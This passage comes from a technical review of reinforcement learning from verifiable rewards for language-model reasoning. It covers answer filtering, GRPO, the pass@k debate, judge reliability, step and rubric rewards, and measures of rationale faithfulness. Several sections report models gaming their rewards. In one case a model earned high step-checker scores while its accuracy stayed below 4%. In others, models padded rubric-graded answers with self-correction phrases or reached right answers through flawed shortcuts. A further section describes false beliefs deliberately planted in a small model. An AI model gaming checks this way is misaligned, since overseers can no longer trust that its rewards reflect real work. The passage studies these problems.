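1. Sound rationales, which have no invalid or missing steps, reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$. Unsound ones do so with a lower probability, $\beta$.
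2. The filter keeps rationales of each kind in proportion to how often they reach the right answer.
3. After training, the model writes the two kinds in the proportions that the filter kept.

($\alpha$ can be below 1 because the model may miscopy its own result, or the reference answer may be wrong.) If $s$ is the share of sound rationales before a round and $s'$ the share after it, then

$$s' = \frac{s\alpha}{s\alpha + (1-s)\beta}, \qquad \frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$$

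So each round multiplies the odds of soundness by $\alpha/\beta$. The table starts from a model that produces sound rationales 40% of the time, with $\alpha$ = 0.9.

| $\beta$ | Sound share after one round | After two rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 93% | 48% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 68% | 66% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, the unsound rationales use a shortcut that reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning does. The model is right 90% of the time, and filtering leaves the share of unsound rationales at 60%.

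The ratio depends on the answer format. In one round, the odds can at most roughly double on yes-or-no questions, but they rise 90-fold if the answer is a number and $\beta$ is only 0.01.

Chang and colleagues proved a version of this result for their simplified loop. If the model starts with enough ability, the unsound share of its training data falls to zero as the rounds continue. In their two-step example, which starts at 60% accuracy per step, this share is 31% in the first round, then 17%, 4% and 0.2%. $\beta$ also falls, from 25% to 18% and then 9%, because an unsound rationale reaches the correct answer only if it contains two mistakes, and the model makes fewer mistakes each round. But the proof assumes that the model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so it doesn't cover a model that favours one mistake that happens to lead to the correct answer.

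Their experiments are also relevant to the third premise. GPT-2 gave extra probability to the most common steps in its training data instead of reproducing the mix exactly. Those steps were correct, so it improved faster than the theory predicted. The same tendency would presumably do harm if most of the kept rationales shared a flaw.

Removing duplicates can make the second premise false. Suppose nine of ten correct solutions use the same sound equations and the tenth uses an unsound set. Keeping one solution per set of equations, as Yuan and colleagues did for variety, would raise the unsound share from 10% to 50%.

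### A theorem for GRPO

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the same argument for GRPO, which weights each attempt by its advantage over the rest of its group. They assume that $\alpha > \beta$, because pretraining has taught the model a good deal of logic, and that the groups are large enough to give stable averages. If $p$ is the share of sound rationales and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting this from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$ gives the average advantage of each kind:

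$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

When $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound rationales have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative average advantage, so updates tend to make sound reasoning more likely. With $p$ = 0.4, $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.2, the averages are about +0.84 and −0.56. If $\beta$ is instead 0.9, the same as $\alpha$, both averages are zero and the updates don't favour sound reasoning.

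GRPO can reinforce an unsound rationale even when the theorem holds. In the first example, an unsound rationale that reaches the right answer has an advantage of +1.04, the same as a sound rationale that reaches it. The average for unsound rationales is negative only because four out of five of them reach a wrong answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) confirms that an outcome check gives no help beyond penalising wrong answers. On tasks where a program could also check the reasons for each decision, an outcome check alone was no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones.

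The theorem applies to any trait that correlates with right answers, not only soundness. Wen and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why R1-Zero's rationales grew longer during training. They argue that long rationales reach the right answer more often than short ones, so GRPO reinforces length.

Wen and colleagues accept that $\alpha > \beta$ may not always hold. A bias from pretraining could lead to the right answer by coincidence, and GRPO might then reinforce that bias. The theorem also covers only the training questions, so experiments are needed to test whether the improvement carries over to new ones.

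### The dispute over whether RLVR adds ability

Wen and colleagues were responding to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which argued that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, without giving it new reasoning abilities. The paper's evidence is that trained models do better than their base models (the same models before RLVR) with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtake them with many. The table shows results from one of the paper's GRPO runs, with Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems held out from training.

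| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on rationales from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each had. Yue and colleagues therefore think distillation can add reasoning patterns that RLVR can't.

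None of this contradicts the argument for filtering. Suppose a model reasons soundly about a problem once in 500 attempts. Filtering can make that reasoning common by multiplying its odds, which would be a large practical gain but would hardly change pass@*k* at very large *k*. If the model never reasons soundly about the problem, multiplying the odds leaves them at zero.

Wen and colleagues objected that pass@*k* counts correct answers reached by luck, which accumulate over hundreds of attempts. They proposed CoT-Pass@*K*, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if a judge model also accepts its reasoning. If two of eight attempts reach the right answer and the judge accepts the reasoning in one of those two, pass@4 is 0.79 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.5.

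They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@*k*, the base model caught up. Under CoT-Pass@*K*, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. In one of its lucky answers, the base model assumed that a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola was a square, which the problem doesn't say, and still got the correct answer of 480. The difference was less clear on two easier problem sets, and RLVR brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

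Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about luck. They read the correct solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid rationale for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. They also found that base models overtook trained ones on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. These checks show that the base model's rare successes are often not lucky guesses, though the AIME sample is tiny.

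Wen and colleagues also tracked the reasoning during their own training run. Among correct answers, the share with reasoning the judge accepted rose slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can't remove the remaining flaws once every attempt in a group is correct.

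### Testing the judge

The reliability of CoT-Pass@*K* depends on the reliability of its judge. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, had it check each rationale three times, and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this judge and two larger ones on 720 correct solutions. They made four altered copies of each solution and recorded how often the judges accepted the reasoning.

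| Version of the solution | Judge of Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 62% | 25% | 54% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges mostly rejected solutions with a wrong final answer, but did so less often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. A judge checking the mathematics should have rejected those solutions at least as often, since more of their content was wrong. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges' verdicts depended largely on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

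The test is somewhat harsh, because a judge might reasonably treat one wrong digit as a typing error, and the researchers did not check whether each changed number affected later steps. On real solutions, Qwen3.6 accepted 61.6% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models, the family Wen and colleagues studied, and 94.8% of those from newer models, so its verdicts do reflect some difference between the solutions. The gap Wen and colleagues found may well reflect better reasoning, or at least more complete solutions, but a judge's approval is weak evidence that a given rationale is sound.

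CoT-Pass@*K* adds little on the newer models. With 64 attempts, it averaged 4.1 points below pass@*k*, compared with 19.7 points for the older ones.

The other side's evidence is also weaker than it first looked. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested nine public RLVR models at the usual limits on response length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, with the trained model ahead when given few attempts and behind when given many, and even that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The length limits also distort the comparison, because base models tend to write longer responses. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's attempts and 12.2% of the trained model's.

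With a much higher limit and 1,060 new problems, Yang did find crossovers for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no supported loss. Where trained models fell behind, 2% to 3% of the problems accounted for the gap. The base model had sometimes solved these problems, while the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Training made other problems of similar difficulty easier. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

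*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. If so, sound reasoning can become more common on average while disappearing on some problems.

Adding solutions from outside can help with problems the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, then trained them with GRPO, and repeated this process for three rounds. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. These scores, like Yang's, depend only on final answers.

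*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) discounts luck without a judge. Its measure, Cover@$\tau$, counts a problem as solved only if at least a fraction $\tau$ of the attempts are correct. Random guessing soon fails as $\tau$ rises, but a shortcut that reliably gives correct answers passes as easily as sound reasoning.

### Shortcuts that nearly always work

Reliable shortcuts are the main difficulty with the first premise, because $\beta$ is an average over very different kinds of unsound reasoning. In the example with $\beta$ = 0.2, suppose that the unsound 60% of rationales consist of 10% that use a shortcut with a success rate of 90% and 50% that are muddled and succeed 6% of the time. Together they succeed in 12 of every 60 cases, so $\beta$ is still 0.2. But the rounds now go differently:

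| | Sound | Shortcut | Muddled | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.20 |
| After one round | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 80% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.88 |

The first round raises the share of sound rationales to 75%, as before. Most of the remaining unsound rationales are shortcuts, which the filter can't separate from sound reasoning. The sound share stops rising at 80%, although the simple calculation predicted 93% after two rounds and more in later rounds.

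Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training as coincidental successes become rarer. It does fall in Chang and colleagues' example, where unsound reasoning succeeds only through two independent mistakes. When unsound reasoning includes a reliable shortcut, filtering raises $\beta$ instead, because it removes the kinds of unsound reasoning that fail.

If a shortcut reaches the correct answer more often than sound reasoning does, filtering makes the reasoning worse. A long derivation gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so a sound approach might succeed 70% of the time and a shortcut 90%. If 40% of the model's attempts were sound at the start, 34% would be sound after one round, and accuracy would rise slightly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which average reward rises while performance on the intended task declines, and derives conditions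 for it.

Models do take such shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that answer hard science questions by guessing a result and checking that it fits, without deriving it. The paper conjectures that RLVR encourages this because guessing and checking works better than giving up, and a guessed answer gets the same reward as a derived one. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by training models with and without such a reward.

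### False beliefs planted in a small model

It is usually hard to know which errors a model holds and whether training has removed them. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju solved this problem by planting errors in Qwen3-4B (*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, 2026). They fine-tuned one version to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*" and to count from zero when asked for the *k*-th smallest value, so it gave the second smallest when *k* was 1.

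The model then trained itself in a loop like STaR's. It wrote short tasks, such as counting the prices in a list that are at most 7, and programs to compute the answers. It attempted each task eight times, seeing the description but not the program. The filter kept the correct attempts from tasks the model solved one to seven times, and the model trained on these.

When the answers came from the model's own programs, the loop could not correct the "at most" error. The programs contained the same misreading, so the answer key was wrong on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check in the first round of one run. Such a key reverses $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the filter rejects reasoning from the correct reading and accepts reasoning from the wrong one. After three rounds, the model gave the true answer in at most 3% of samples on test questions where the two readings differ.

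Chauhan and colleagues then took the answer key from programs written by the original model, which did not have the planted error. In four runs, the share of true answers rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds, and one run that continued for six rounds reached 88%. Correct keys also reduced an error that nobody had planted. Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the model rounded the wrong way in 61% of samples on questions of this kind. Training on answers from running the code reduced this to 4%. So the filter can remove a false belief when the key is right and the model sometimes gets the right answer.

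The error about the *k*-th smallest value was harder to remove. The model made it in 99% to 100% of samples, so almost no attempt matched a correct key. In the longest standard run, the filter admitted 1 to 28 such tasks per round, and after six rounds the model still made the error 96% of the time. In one later run, the rate fell to 61%. The fall began when the model had trained on only eight of these tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

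Correcting the "at most" error also taught the model a new wrong rule. When the limit did not appear in the list, the model increasingly counted the next value above it. In one case, it counted 17 among the prices that were at most 16. In the run that reached 88%, the share of answers that were too high on such lists rose from 7% to 46%. The planted error does not affect answers on these lists, since "less than 16" and "at most 16" give the same count when no price is 16. A test that used only lists containing the limit would have shown the planted error almost completely corrected and missed the new one.

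The training data did little to steer the model away from the new rule. Of the 10,924 tasks about "at most" that the model wrote, only four had a list that left out the limit. On nearly all the others, the true rule and the new one gave the same answer, so the filter could not favour either. Of 840 kept rationales that the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still reached the right count. In another check of the same rationales, 29% began by stating the false belief. The researchers asked the model for tasks with lists that left out the limit, but it wrote none in 2,061 attempts.

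The experiment was small, with one model of 4 billion parameters and only 76 to 466 training examples per round in the runs with planted errors. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on filtered attempts, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The new rule may also come partly from how the errors were planted, because every example that taught the "at most" error had the limit in its list. The advantage of an independent answer key and the overcounting both appeared in all four runs, but the six-round figures come from a single run.

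## Training with checks on the steps

An answer filter can't distinguish a reliable shortcut from sound reasoning, so several groups have added a step check, in which people or a model judge the individual steps. The first thorough comparison of the two approaches appeared in 2022, the same year as STaR. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K in several ways, then had people look for mistakes in the solutions that reached the right answer.

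### Answers and steps on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues compared a version of STaR that drew 96 random samples per problem, instead of making one greedy attempt, with fine-tuning on the human solutions. They count the latter as supervision of the steps because a person wrote each one. They also trained two verifiers, one on final answers, like V-STaR's, and the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

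The verifiers could pick the best of 96 solutions at test time and could also replace the answer filter during training. With the answer-trained verifier, the model trained on its highest-scoring solution to each problem. With the step-trained verifier, the model wrote 96 candidates for each next step and continued from the highest-scoring one.

| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong final answers | Flawed share of correct answers |
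|---|---|---|---|
| STaR with 96 samples | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then answer filter | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| STaR with 96 samples | Answer-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer-trained verifier in place of the filter | Answer-trained verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |
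| Human solutions, then answer-trained verifier | Answer-trained verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step-trained verifier | Step-trained verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, STaR got almost as many answers right as fine-tuning on human solutions, but its correct answers were nearly twice as likely to contain flawed reasoning. These flaw rates are rough because they come from 200 correct solutions per method and the raters often disagreed. STaR's rate of 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts only solutions where both raters saw a mistake, and 31.7%, which counts solutions where at least one did.

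One problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. In its flawed solution, the model correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12.

The answer-trained verifier agreed with people's labels on 85% of steps, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step was easier for it than working out the answer. This would explain why using it in place of the filter cut the flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human labels on steps. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where an invalid step seldom leads to the right answer.

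It may not hold for all of mathematics either. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) tested two newer models built to score steps and found that their scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the reasoning, with lucky guesses scoring about as well as good solutions.

### A smaller reward for flawed positives

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. They had three models attempt competition problems, and a judge, Qwen3-32B, found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the attempts with correct answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that had flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

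This result is less encouraging than that of Wen and colleagues, who saw sound reasoning rise slowly in their run, so the trend may depend on the model and the judge. The flawed share could also hold steady because the model keeps reaching harder problems, where flaws are more common.

Ding and colleagues think flawed positives help early in training and hinder it later. When they treated every flawed positive as a wrong answer from the start, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with ordinary RLVR, but ended up higher. A model that can't yet solve a problem soundly may still learn something useful from a flawed solution. Once it can, rewarding flawed and sound solutions equally doesn't steer it toward the sound ones.

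Their method, flawed-aware policy optimisation (FAPO), gives a sound correct attempt a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong attempt −1. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $a$ of the attempts are sound and a share $b$ are wrong, the average is $a - b$, so a flawed positive has the advantage

$$A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{0 - (a - b)}{\sigma} = \frac{b - a}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive while wrong attempts outnumber sound ones and negative afterwards, so the change from encouraging flawed positives to discouraging them happens by itself, separately for each problem.

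| Eight attempts | Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Any correct attempt under ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 | +1.29 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 | +0.38 |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed | +0.58 | −1.73 | – | 0 |

In the last row, FAPO still discourages the flawed attempts, while ordinary GRPO learns nothing.

The point where the sign changes is adjustable, and the default did not give the best score. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with no penalty and 36.8 with the rewards above. A heavier penalty, which discourages flawed positives as soon as there is one sound attempt for every two wrong ones, raised the score to 39.6. So even if flawed positives help early on, the model didn't need that help for as long as the default allows.

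Running a 32-billion-parameter judge on every attempt would be too slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a detector with 4 billion parameters. They had Qwen3-32B look for the first error in each of a large set of solutions with correct answers, checking each solution three times, and kept only the solutions on which all three checks agreed. The detector earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Because it could get a yes-or-no verdict right by guessing, it also loses part of a point for pointing to the wrong step. If the error is in step 3 of 10 and the detector points to step 7, it loses 0.4 and earns 0.6.

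The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, with Qwen3-32B judging the reasoning. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary RLVR | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary RLVR | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
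| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The method barely reduced the problem on the multiple-choice test, where the problem was worst. The drop on AIME may be partly an artefact, because the judge also labelled the detector's training data, and the trained model may have learned to write in a way that this judge accepts. People checked 20 solutions with correct answers from each model on each test. They found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions after ordinary RLVR and 9 of 60 after FAPO, which also suggests that FAPO reduces flaws, but the sample is small.

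### "Miracle steps"

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* studies how a model gets from bad reasoning to a right answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with outcome rewards and had it solve 170 problems four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of fault types, and four PhD students then checked the solutions by hand and revised the list.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
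|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out that $x$ is zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Striking out both 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct $x$ = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
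| Error with no effect on the answer | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. A solution that forgets to rule out zero may otherwise be fine, but a miracle step leaves the answer with no support.

To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers during pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed, though they note that the evidence is only correlational.

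Stronger models of the time also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions where all of Qwen3-4B's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning, people found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Some of o4-mini's solutions may have been judged flawed because they showed so little working.

### Marking schemes as a reward

The same researchers then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric, a marking scheme for the whole solution:

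1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point scheme for each training problem. It has to suit any valid method and ask for specific things, such as stating the conditions for an operation or linking one step to the next.
2. Gemini marks a collection of solutions using these schemes, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce the marks.
3. During reinforcement learning, this smaller model marks each attempt, and the mark, scaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward.

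They report ordinary pass@*k* and a verified version, which is much like CoT-Pass@*K* with Gemini as the judge. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model trained on outcomes scored 57.9% on the ordinary measure and 26.7% on the verified one. The model trained on rubrics scored 83.9% and 62.6%.

In Gemini's count, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and so had more places for mistakes.

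One problem shows the change. A point goes through the same three operations six times (reflect in the *x*-axis, move up 2, reflect in the *y*-axis) and ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model trained on outcomes worked backwards but counted each reversed operation as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return the point to where it was. The model trained on rubrics found this pattern and used it, but then miscalculated one point in an unnecessary final check. Both solutions count as flawed positives, though only the first would be a bad example to learn from.

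This may be why the human labels show a smaller improvement than the headline figures. In the sample that people checked, 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 solutions with correct answers were flawed (38%), compared with 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). The rubric reward helped by raising the number of sound solutions from 251 to 304, but the number of flawed ones stayed about the same.

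Some of the help may also have come from Gemini itself. Unlike a bare answer, a marking scheme written by a much stronger model contains information about how to solve the problem. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of the model that wrote them.

### How accurate the checkers are

Ding and colleagues tested their detector and other models on correct-answer solutions from ProcessBench, a public set in which people have marked the errors.

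| Checker | Share of flagged solutions that were flawed | Share of flawed solutions that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| FAPO's detector (4 billion parameters) | 87.5% | 91.4% |

The weaker checkers mostly erred by flagging too much, including trivial details such as an unsimplified fraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same tendency in the miracle-steps study. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but also 93 of the 555 they had passed. Some of the gap between ordinary and verified scores is therefore due to an overly strict judge.

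As training succeeds, fewer solutions have flawed reasoning, so false alarms make up a larger share of the checker's flags. If 10 of 100 solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning, a checker with Gemini's error rates would flag nearly all of those 10 and about 15 of the 90 sound ones. Most of its penalties would fall on sound reasoning, perhaps for leaving out something that a competent reader could supply.

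Rejecting good solutions may still be the less harmful error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that training only slowed down when an automatic check systematically rejected good answers, but improvement could stop early or reverse when the check systematically accepted some kind of bad answer. If step checks behave the same way, the flaws that a checker keeps missing are the main concern. Of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed.

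At least at small sizes, a general-purpose model with good instructions is not an adequate substitute for a model trained to judge reasoning. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing the trained judge with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given the same rubric, lowered average accuracy from 54.89% to 51.54%.

Checking also takes money and time. FAPO's detector generated about 3,000 tokens for each solution it checked, more than the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models generated to solve the problem. Ding and colleagues kept the extra training time below 20% by running the checks in parallel with other work. Rubrics are much cheaper than having a strong model mark every step, because writing a rubric takes one call to Gemini per problem, while scoring each step of ten solutions takes roughly 200.

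### Rewards that a model can game

A reward for good steps gives a model more ways to earn credit without solving the problem. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps, which produced the gaps in reasoning that they were trying to remove. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used only the scores of step-checking models to train a small model. Its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

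Most methods therefore base the reward mainly on the final answer. Even then, extra credit for the steps of wrong attempts can favour reasoning that is fluent but incorrect. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the average step score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score. The step scores then rank the wrong attempts against each other without raising their average reward.

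Models can game rubrics too. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with an earlier rubric method that gives one score to the whole response. The average number of self-correcting phrases per response on AIME 2025 rose from 0.9 to 25.4, apparently because the rubrics rewarded visible checking. By their definition, 48.1% of the responses were repetitive, compared with 56.8% for the untrained model, so the rubric reward mainly changed the form of the repetition rather than causing it.

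### Replications in 2026

Xie and colleagues confirm that flawed positives are common. They used a judge model to check 388 Qwen3-8B solutions with correct answers and found at least one wrong step in 194 of them, or half. Only 18.2% of the individual steps were wrong. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right, and an outcome reward would have discouraged those steps along with the wrong ones.

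Their own method ties each rubric item to a particular step. It compares the step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in the model's other attempts, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for that step's tokens only. A bad step in a successful attempt can then lose credit while the steps around it gain. The comparison is crude, because step 3 of one solution may serve a different purpose from step 3 of another.

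| Reward | Qwen3-8B, average of six mathematics tests | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answers only (DAPO, a refined GRPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The gains over an outcome reward are 5.2 and 3.5 points. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so the same doubt about help from a stronger model applies. On AIME 2025, the judge found no flaws in the 14 correct solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model trained on step scores, and found flaws in 2 of the 12 correct solutions it produced when trained with one score per response. These samples are too small to show a difference.

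*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a smaller replication with mixed results, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, rewarding either the final answer or the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the human solution. Accuracy was 63.7% with the step reward and 53.8% with the answer reward.

The reasoning got worse after training with the step reward. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the rationales were valid, compared with 40% after training with the answer reward and 56% before any training. These detailed results contradict the abstract, which describes the step-rewarded rationales as more valid. The model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, which a check on individual calculations would not catch. A reward weighted 90% on the step score and 10% on the final answer did better, with 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid rationales. With the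 weights reversed, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with the answer reward alone.

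## Whether the answer depends on the written rationale

Checking each step of a rationale can show that the rationale is valid, but not that the model used it to reach its answer.

When asked where a woman could store her sunglasses, GPT-J trained with STaR wrote that people keep sunglasses in purses and chose "purse". Zelikman and colleagues found it encouraging that the model left gender out of its explanation, but they note that a model could choose answers in a biased way and then write unbiased rationales for them. The rationale therefore doesn't show whether the word "woman" determined the answer.

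### Causal importance

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure how much a model's answer depends on its rationale. They cut the rationale off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it assigns to the answer it gave after the full rationale. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used a similar test to look for rationales written after the model had already settled on an answer.

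Let $p_k$ be the probability of the answer after the first $k$ tokens of the rationale, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ of them. Causal importance is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

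Suppose a café sells 14 coffees at 3 dollars each and 6 cakes at 5 dollars each, and two models have to work out its total sales. Both write the same three-step rationale. For simplicity, the table shows the rationale cut only at the end of each step.

| Last step included | Probability of "72", model A | Probability of "72", model B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 3 = 42 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 6 × 5 = 30 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
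| 42 + 30 = 72 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Causal importance** | **0.25** | **0.002** |

Model A's answer depends on its written rationale. Model B gave its answer a probability close to 1 after one step, so the rest of its rationale made little difference. A low score doesn't prove that the whole rationale had no effect, because the first few words could have determined the answer.

### Sufficiency

A rationale can influence the answer and still be too vague for anyone else to follow, so Yu and colleagues also measure sufficiency, which is whether another model can recover the answer from the rationale alone. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the rationale and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

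In the café example, "14 × 3 = 42, 6 × 5 = 30, then add them" is enough to get 72 without the question, so it would score 1 whether model A or model B had written it. "Multiply each quantity by its price and add the results" would score 0 if GPT-4o-mini could find 72 only when it also had the question. A rationale can score 1 with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Using GPT-4.1-mini as the checking model gave nearly the same scores.

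### Training on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check. The tasks include rotating a grid of numbers, sorting words and solving small sudokus. They started from a version of the model that could follow instructions but had no RLVR training.

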